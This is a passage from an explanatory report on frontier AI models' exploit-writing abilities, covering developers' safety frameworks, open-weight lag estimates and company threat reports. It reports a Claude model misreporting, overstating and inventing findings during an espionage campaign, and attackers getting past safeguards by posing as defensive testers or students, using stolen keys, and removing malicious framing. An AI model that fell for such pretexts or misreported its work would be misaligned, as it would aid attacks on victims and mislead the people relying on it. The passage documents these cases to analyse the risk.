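Anthropic benefits if people believe that its model is uniquely powerful, and several critics have called its claims marketing. Stenberg described the announcement as an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Schneier, despite being impressed by the Firefox figure, has also dismissed the Mythos claims as marketing, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. The essay adds that Schneier apparently advises AISLE and based that judgement mainly on its research. Other commentators, including Gary Marcus and Cal Newport, cited the same research. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because much of it rests on one experiment that did not test whether models could build an exploit.

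A commercial motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Some sceptics also have commercial interests. AISLE competes with the AI companies for customers, and its argument that the system matters more than the model helps it sell its own system. It also promotes its public record of discoveries as a match for Mythos. Stenberg has no scanning tool to sell, which makes his doubts about discovery more persuasive. On exploits, the evidence with the least commercial interest behind it comes from AISI and the academic benchmarks, and it supports Anthropic's claims.

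The penetration tester's verdict is close to Epoch AI's, but more favourable to Anthropic on finding flaws. The tester's essay concluded that Mythos Preview was probably much better than other models at both finding and exploiting flaws, though not much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in general, and that older models might be better value for most work. Epoch AI also rejected the idea that the model's abilities were just hype. It expected wide access to these abilities to force organisations to install fixes much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

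Security companies also gain from alarm. Palo Alto Networks introduced a paid service for defending against frontier AI in the same April post that described its tests. By August it was selling an expanded version that used Mythos 5, according to its *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). In May the company estimated that organisations had three to five months, or until mid-October at the latest, before attackers broadly gained the abilities of the best cyber models. The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but not one that involved new abilities.

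## What have Google, Meta and other developers reported?

Google rates a model by how much more harm attackers could do with its help, whereas OpenAI rates a model by what it can do alone. None of the Gemini models Google assessed in 2025 reached the level it considers critical for cyber attacks. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published less and set different thresholds. The leading Chinese developers publish little or nothing about exploit development.

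### Google's cyber level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls dangerous levels of ability Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, includes one for cyber attacks, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If an attack on a country's payment system would cost £10 billion, and a model raises attackers' chance of succeeding in a given year from 1% to 3%, the model adds £200 million a year in expected harm, even if no such attack ever happens. Google has to estimate both the size and the probability, so it can't determine from test scores alone whether a model has reached the level. Its cybersecurity experts review the results and decide.

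Google measures the uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if it is no better than its rivals. Google considers rival models at the next step, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little danger.

Google requires safeguards against misuse and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before outsiders can use a model that reaches the level. It does not require these safeguards while it is developing the model or using it internally. OpenAI's Critical rating, by contrast, triggers stronger protections during development too. Google covers the danger of a model acting against its developers' wishes under separate levels.

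#### How the level changed

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, covered four areas, including cybersecurity. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that Google was the third leading AI company to adopt such a policy, and dates the later versions to February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework had two cyber levels, one for models that could fully automate attacks on organisations with limited security and one for models that cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Since September 2025, Google has kept only the second, without the tenfold figure. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over AISI's small, weakly defended network by itself, which would be relevant to the automation level Google dropped. Under the current wording, such a result counts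 only as evidence of how much harm attackers could do.

#### The alert threshold

Google doesn't test every version of a model in full, so it also sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. The threshold is meant to identify models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses it, Google analyzes the model more closely and makes a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can raise the threshold instead.

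An alert is thus a warning that a model may soon reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google also has a stronger category, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", for models that might already have reached it. OpenAI used almost the same words about Astra in August 2026.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 Pro

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), built the company's main cyber test from records of real attacks. It analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks in 20 countries, grouped attacks into seven typical kinds, and looked for the stages that cost attackers the most and where AI might save them money. The test has 50 capture-the-flag challenges, 12 of them hard enough for an experienced professional. Some require an exploit for a known flaw, while others test skills such as reconnaissance or staying hidden.

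Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was the first Gemini model to cross the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a related model, also crossed it. Google concluded that neither had reached the critical level.

According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11 it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts read the records of those attempts and thought it could probably have solved both as intended.

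The model got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. With 200 attempts, a model with a 2% chance of success on each would almost certainly solve the challenge. The number of attempts also varied between models, so part of the rise from 6 to 11 could come from extra attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved almost all of the hard challenges at least once, but the score doesn't measure how reliably it could solve them.

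By then the test was nearly saturated. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each requiring a complete attack with several stages, such as exploring a network, exploiting one flaw, exploring further from there and then exploiting a second. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google relied on this result to conclude that the model was above the alert threshold but below the critical level.

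The conclusion was reasonable, because a skilled person still has to run the attack if the model can't link the stages together. That limits how many more people could carry one out. But the report counts only complete solutions, not partial progress, and Google called the results preliminary.

Other testers reported broadly similar results. Outside evaluators found Gemini 3 Pro faster than people at some well-defined tasks, including basic reverse engineering, but weaker on hard ones. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did poorly on ExploitGym.

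#### Why good exploits may not be enough

Under Google's method, a model can also be excellent at writing exploits and still fall short of the critical level. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For every attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of that phase AI could take over.

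Suppose an attack costs £100,000, including £40,000 for exploits. A model that wrote perfect exploits for free would cut the total to £60,000, far short of the tenfold reduction described in the February 2025 version. To reach that, the model would also have to cut the cost of the other phases from £60,000 to £10,000.

Averages like these can understate the danger from people who cannot get an exploit at any price, because a model that writes one might make an attack possible for them. The newer wording, about expected harm, accounts for this better than the earlier wording, about a fixed reduction in cost.

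The change in wording makes Google's conclusions harder to compare over time. Changes to its criteria can affect the outcome of an assessment. For chemical and biological weapons, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, because Google had recalibrated the threshold to real-world harm. In cybersecurity, both generations crossed the alert threshold.

### The Gemini 4 models

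Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google first released Argon to a select group of defenders through its Fairwind Program. According to Google, Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. The discovery shows that Argon can find flaws, but it isn't strong evidence that Argon could have exploited this one.

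Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much more than the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate sections on cyber threat models, the assessment against the critical level, independent testing, and how well the cyber safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

On 28 October, four weeks after Argon, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) claims "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" for it in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. As with Argon, cyber defenders got it first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

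Google reported that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-Bench Pro with its guardrails off, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article by the "AI-assisted" staff of the news site The Culled Criterion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 85.4%. The gap is about five of the test's 183 flaws, so the two models are probably close at finding flaws in browser software. The score can't show whether Carbon has caught up at exploiting flaws, where Astra made its largest gains, because SEC-Bench Pro doesn't require an exploit.

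Google can add safeguards before a model reaches the critical level, so limiting a model to vetted defenders doesn't mean that it has reached that level. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview, although no policy required it to.

### Meta

Meta began publishing cyber tests of its own models before it had a safety framework. In 2024 it tested whether its Llama 3 models could attack a simulated network on their own. The models could map the network and identify its services, but could not use what they found to break into a machine. Meta also studied volunteers who attempted attacks with and without a model's help.

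Meta's first framework, from February 2025, describes outcomes Meta wants to prevent. In one, a model takes over a large company's network from start to finish, even though the company follows best practice by keeping its software updated and requiring more than a password to sign in. In another, a model finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can fix them.

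Meta rates a model High if it would significantly help bring about one of these outcomes without making it possible, and Critical if it would uniquely enable the outcome in a way that Meta could not prevent. Meta committed to keeping a High model within a small research team until it had reduced the risk, and to stopping development of a Critical one.

Meta updated the framework before it released Muse Spark in April 2026. In the model's safety report, Meta concluded that Muse Spark could not autonomously carry out the cyber attacks in its threat scenarios. This conclusion is about whole attacks, so Muse Spark could still be good at some parts of exploit writing. The break-ins during security tests in the summer of 2026, including one by a Meta model, don't contradict the conclusion, because they mostly relied on basic methods and Meta's scenario is a takeover of a well-protected company.

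### xAI

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August of that year, describes Grok 4's cyber knowledge and exploitation ability as "a significant step up from prior models". But outside testers found that it was still below the level of a human professional at carrying out whole attacks. xAI was more worried about the model's knowledge of biology, which significantly exceeded that of human experts.

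The judgement is weak evidence about current Grok models. "Human professional" could mean either a practitioner or an expert on AISI's scale, and a model could be far above the first but far below the second. The judgement is also more than a year old and predates the jump that AISI and others saw in the spring of 2026.

xAI relies heavily on refusals. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month later, describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, especially those that would make chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons easier to develop. Under the risk framework that xAI adopted in August 2025, a model is acceptable for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This measures how the model behaves when people ask for help openly. It doesn't measure how good the help would be if someone got past the refusals.

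### Developers that publish little

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member has a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Having a framework doesn't guarantee that a developer publishes test results. The group acknowledges that setting thresholds for these risks, and testing models against them, can be difficult.

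DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the best-known Chinese developers, publish little or nothing about whether their models can write exploits. Chinese research institutes have done more, assessing AI's use in cyber attacks alongside other severe risks. The best public evidence about the companies' models comes from benchmarks that other people ran. In May 2026, the models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ranked near the bottom of ExploitBench, and Z.ai's came last on ExploitGym.

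These results suggest that the Chinese models were well behind at the time, but two benchmarks are a poor substitute for a developer's own testing. Outside researchers may not know how to get the best performance from a model, and they usually get access only after its release. A company's decision not to publish test results isn't evidence that its models are weak.

### One model under four sets of rules

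Suppose a model can, without help, turn most newly fixed flaws in ordinary business software into working exploits within a day. It can also take over small, badly maintained networks, but it fails against well-defended companies and can't find zero-days in hardened software. With its safeguards on, it answers 3% of restricted requests.

| Developer | What the developer asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
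| Google | Does it help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm? | Above the alert threshold, and possibly at the critical level |
| Meta, 2025 wording | Could it take over a well-protected company, or reliably exploit zero-days in well-secured software? | Not Critical, but High if it helps significantly towards either |
| xAI | Does it answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests? | Acceptable for release |
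| OpenAI | Does it remove a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks? | High, but not Critical |

For Google, the result depends on what attackers would do with the exploits. If criminals could use them to shut down hundreds of hospitals that are slow to install updates, the expected harm might be severe even if none of the hospitals were well protected. The same attacks would not make the model Critical for Meta, because both of Meta's outcomes involve well-protected systems. This difference matters in practice because the attacks that the NCSC reported in November 2026 relied on old weaknesses.

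If the safeguards get worse and the model now answers 8 of every 100 restricted requests, it fails xAI's test even though its abilities haven't changed. Its Google level stays the same because that level describes what a model could do without safeguards, but Google would find it harder to justify a release.

If a competitor then releases an equally capable model, Google's level doesn't change, because its baseline is a world without generative AI. Under Meta's 2025 wording, the competitor's release could change the rating, because a model is Critical only if it uniquely enables an attack. Two companies correctly applying their own rules could therefore report the same model differently, one as above its threshold and the other as below.

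## How far behind are models that anyone can download?

Most of the safeguards that follow from these ratings work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI can filter requests to Astra, ban a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes an open-weight model permanently loses those options, because anyone can keep a copy, run it unmonitored and train it not to refuse requests. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long defenders have before attackers can get the same exploit-writing ability without filters.

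A weaker model may matter more to criminals than a stronger one if they can use it in private. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues this about GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Saxe thinks no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but agents that help with every stage of a break-in could transform it. If so, a test of exploit writing measures only part of how an open-weight model helps an attacker.

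### AISI's estimate: four to seven months

UK AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their release dates. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, does this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which test exploit writing among other skills, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each also had ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network, under AISI's usual token limit.

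| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That is slightly generous to V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the best even when new. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It gives only that range for the earlier tests, so outsiders can't check how much the gap narrowed.

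The short tasks are better evidence than the simulated networks because AISI has far more of them. A model can also stall on a network for reasons that have little to do with hacking. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stopped. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan.

The token limit seems to have mattered less here than in AISI's other work. When the institute repeated the short-task test with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

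The study has larger limits as a guide to exploit writing. Only 8 of the 70 tasks are at expert level, and AISI reports no separate lag for exploits. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro also matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, which predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump as the two newer closed models.

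Open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt, but repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of completing the task.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to. In its first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI reported that the best US model solved over 20% more cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best, but it did not estimate the lag in months. The table gives the main cyber scores from its later evaluations.

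| Published | Open-weight model | Test | Score | Best US score | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% | Not given |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% | Not given |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 8 months, five subjects together |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% | 4 months, cyber only |
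| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% | 4 months, cyber only |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32% | 76.2%, average of leading models | Not given |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is CAISI's own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. In December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was behind even older American models on cyber tasks. It also scored lower on Cybench than gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so the best open-weight model at hacking has not always been Chinese.

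To estimate a lag, CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success.

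In the May evaluation, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

AISI put the same DeepSeek model five months behind on its short cyber tasks. CAISI's figure differs mainly because it gives equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and natural science. Its cyber part uses only one test, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of that test's tasks. When the two institutes assessed GLM-5.2 on cyber ability alone, both matched it to Opus 4.6, although they used different tests. Four months is therefore the best-supported estimate of the cyber lag at that time.

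#### Doubts about the comparisons

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models, not eight. CAISI replies that it committed to its tests in advance. That answers the charge of cherry-picking, but some of the tests are private, so DeepSeek can't rerun them. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

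The politics around CAISI are another reason for suspicion. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented the first DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a good reason to read the scores separately from the announcement, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores themselves, since CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.2 matches a British institute's and isn't especially flattering to American companies.

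#### Scores for American models

CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include some of the few government test results on how well American models write exploits. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote its own version of ExploitBench and ran it with the developers' external filters off. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%.

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself for the original benchmark, and the model averaged 60%. CAISI's figure is close to that, so a government body has now roughly reproduced the benchmark's most important average. The report doesn't give the number of complete exploits for each model.

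### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The lag also depends on which part of an attack is measured. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's next major model in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model completed The Last Ones, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April, in one of ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

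Kimi K3 was about three months behind at taking over a weakly defended network and further behind at writing complete exploits for hardened software. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar weakness on real products, where the model made progress on finding flaws but produced no verified attack.

Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's reported ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to KrASIA. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the new model's exploit-writing ability was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

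Anthropic's researchers concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people think open-weight models are dangerous, but the Japanese result and a separate CAISI assessment in September, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, support the same conclusion.

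Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases the six-to-seven-month estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with closed models on Epoch AI's index of many cyber benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3.

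Irregular also found that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined on a test of finding software flaws. ExploitBench also uses publicly known flaws, so memory may have raised GLM-5.3's score there. However, Irregular has seen closed models rely on remembered code too, and it is unclear whether the comparison favours open or closed models.

### What happens to the safeguards

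Z.ai says it added protections to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that critics say these protections become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, since the screening and monitoring have to run alongside the model.

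Even those refusals are easy to avoid. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of thirty openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious framing. In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Those techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

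Supporters of open-weight models say the same freedom helps defenders. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong tools without depending on a few companies to decide who gets access. AISI accepts that private hosting and free modification have benefits, including for its own safety research.

### A projection for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models continue to be released 4 to 7 months after the closed models they match, one would match Astra's unfiltered ability between early January and early April 2027.

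The same method would have worked for Mythos Preview, at least on ExploitBench. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the projected period ran from early August to early November. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and that model's average ExploitBench score is within three points of CAISI's score for Mythos Preview. This is only one case, and it compares only average scores.

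The gap in ability depends on the pace of progress as well as the lag in months. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the best model can, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag will mean a wider gap.

### Why the lag might grow or shrink

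The lag could grow if Chinese developers have relied on distillation, which here means training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits, because American companies' safeguards leave few exploit answers to copy. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

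GLM-5.3 is evidence against relying on open-weight models to stay behind. Its score on ExploitBench more than doubled in about two months, while American developers were still restricting exploit requests. According to KrASIA, Z.ai achieved the gain by further training the base model it had used for GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 may already have had much of the general ability needed to write exploits. If other open-weight models are similar, developers could close part of the gap without building larger models.

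People who download a model can also improve it by giving it better instructions and tools, as AISI's engineers did for a closed model, or by retraining it. The ability available to attackers could therefore keep rising after release, and comparisons made on release day won't show that increase.

Developers' decisions about releasing weights may affect the lag as much as their technical progress does. The Chinese company Z.ai held back weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber ability. If such companies kept their strongest models closed, the lag for open-weight models would grow even if Chinese research caught up completely.

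## What do companies' threat reports show attackers doing?

The first threat reports on AI, in early 2024, described state hackers asking chatbots for help with research, translation and small pieces of code. In November 2026, Google described an attacker whose software turned newly released fixes into exploits and launched them without human supervision. In between, companies reported three attackers with exploits for previously unknown flaws that appear to have been written by AI. One, a criminal group, probably never managed to use its exploit. Another, a Chinese-speaking group, got its exploits working in its own lab, but Anthropic has not reported whether they worked on a victim. The third, a lone activist, used an exploit against at least four websites. Most of the attacks in these reports needed no new exploit.

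### How a company makes a threat report

A company that runs its own model can record customers' prompts, the model's answers and, when the model works as an agent, the commands it runs. Software scans this activity for signs of abuse, and investigators follow up. This is how Anthropic found 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Some leads come from outside the company. For example, a tip from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner led Anthropic to a propaganda operation.

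Investigators then try to identify the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) linked one spying operation to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. The evidence was a Russian-speaking operator, familiar methods and targets, and a match with what others had published. That makes the link plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the logs.

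Google also gets evidence from its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organisations affected, so it sometimes finds attacks that used another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly see attacks that used their own models.

A provider can miss much of an attack, as an invented example shows. A criminal wants an exploit for a flaw that a maker of shop software has just fixed. Posing as a student, he asks one company's chatbot to explain what the fix changed. He then gets a second company's model to write a small test program, and finishes the exploit with an open-weight model on his own computer. The first company's logs contain what looks like a homework question, the second's contain what looks like a routine programming job, and neither company's logs contain the exploit.

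In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers posing as students to get past safeguards. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

Attackers also hide among legitimate customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes relay services that pool many accounts at several AI companies, which makes individual users harder to identify. Other attackers steal the keys that businesses use to pay for a model, so the attackers' requests appear under the victim's name. Anthropic found one activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

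Even a complete log may not show whether an attack succeeded. If the model only wrote the exploit and the attacker launched it from elsewhere, the company needs evidence from the victim to find out. Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic calls its September cases the "most notable and novel" it had found, so readers can't use them to estimate how often attackers get help with exploits.

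### 2024 and 2025: old methods, done faster

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first reports together in February 2024. OpenAI had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The closest any of them came to getting help with exploits was a North Korean group's questions about flaws that were already public. OpenAI judged that its models gave these groups only limited help beyond what ordinary tools offer, and Microsoft had seen no especially new kind of attack. Google reached a similar conclusion about Gemini in January 2025, finding that government-backed hackers were working faster with it but had gained no new abilities.

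OpenAI's reports kept to that judgement through 2025. The June edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covered ten cases, some of them cyber threats. By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since its reporting began. It found attackers adding AI to their existing routines instead of building new ones around it, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) gives the example of Russian-language groups trying to refine programs that steal passwords or control a victim's computer. These programs are malware that attackers use after breaking in, not exploits for breaking in.

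Google's next reports were also mainly about malware. In November 2025 its analysts found the first malware that calls an AI model while running, to write new code or disguise itself. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, a service for criminals whose sellers claimed to have their own model, actually ran on commercial models with the safeguards bypassed.

The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from the same month, cover scams and influence operations, and none involves writing exploits. This is only weak evidence that nobody was using ChatGPT to write exploits, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

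Anthropic's data on 832 banned accounts comes closer to a count of attackers seeking exploits. The most common misuse was building attack tools, which 67.3% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). But this category includes malware, so the number who wanted exploits must be smaller, and the data omits accounts that Anthropic failed to catch.

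### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic said that in mid-September it had detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. It named the group GTG-1002 and described it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

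The attackers got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it worked for a security firm doing defensive testing. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, from mapping the networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and made a few other decisions, such as whether to go ahead with an attack.

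The percentage is hard to interpret because a small share of the work can be essential. If a person spends ten minutes choosing a target and approving an attack, and the model then runs two thousand commands, the model has done nearly all the work by volume, but the attack would not have happened without the person. The figure is good evidence that the attackers saved a great deal of labour, but much weaker evidence that the model could have carried out the attacks without them.

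#### How much of it was exploit writing?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using Claude to develop exploits. According to the report, Claude found weaknesses in the targets' systems, wrote attack code to suit them and tested whether it worked. A person then reviewed the results before the attack went further.

Most of the operation, however, ran on open-source tools that security testers already use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The attackers' own software mainly connected those tools to Claude. Anthropic noted that the group relied little on advanced exploit development, and it reported no zero-day. The exploits were ordinary, and the campaign was new because a model coordinated so much of the work.

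Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This problem probably limits exploit writing less than the rest of an intrusion, because it is easier to check whether an exploit works than whether a report of stolen secrets is accurate.

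#### The objections

Several security researchers were unconvinced. Their main complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as the addresses of an attacker's servers) that defenders can search for in their records. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender said the report made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, thought there was probably no practical effect on defenders, because existing defences already detect open-source tools. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to follow instructions so well when everyone else struggled to.

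Beaumont's point about the tools is right, and Anthropic had said much the same, but the point concerns how new the attack was, not whether it happened. Tentler's objection has become less convincing, because later models have done far more on their own in controlled tests, and by 2026 other investigators were finding attackers who used agents in similar ways.

The missing indicators are a more serious problem. Other companies could have used them to look for the same group and perhaps confirm the break-ins, but not to confirm the 80 to 90% figure, because only Anthropic's logs record what Claude did and what people did.

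Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so a few outsiders could check parts of its account. Its announcement originally said that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic later corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The error was large, and it mattered because the attack's speed was one of the main reasons to think it was automated.

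Anthropic's September 2026 report does include server addresses and web domains for several other groups. In it, the company calls the 2025 operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is more cautious than its original wording.

### Exploit help in 2026

Reports in 2026 had much more to say about exploits. The table sets the main cases beside GTG-1002.

| Reported | Attacker | What AI did | Did an exploit work on a victim? | What the company thought AI added |
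|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | GTG-1002, linked to China | Wrote attack code for weaknesses it found | Yes, on some of about 30 targets | Did 80–90% of the operation |
| Google, May 2026 | APT45, a North Korean group | Analysed known flaws and checked exploits for them | Not reported | More exploits than the group could practically manage without AI |
| Google, May 2026 | Criminals | Helped to find and exploit a zero-day | Probably not | Helped with both steps |
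| Anthropic, September 2026 | GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking | Searched for zero-days and wrote exploits | In the group's own lab | Much faster research and exploit design |
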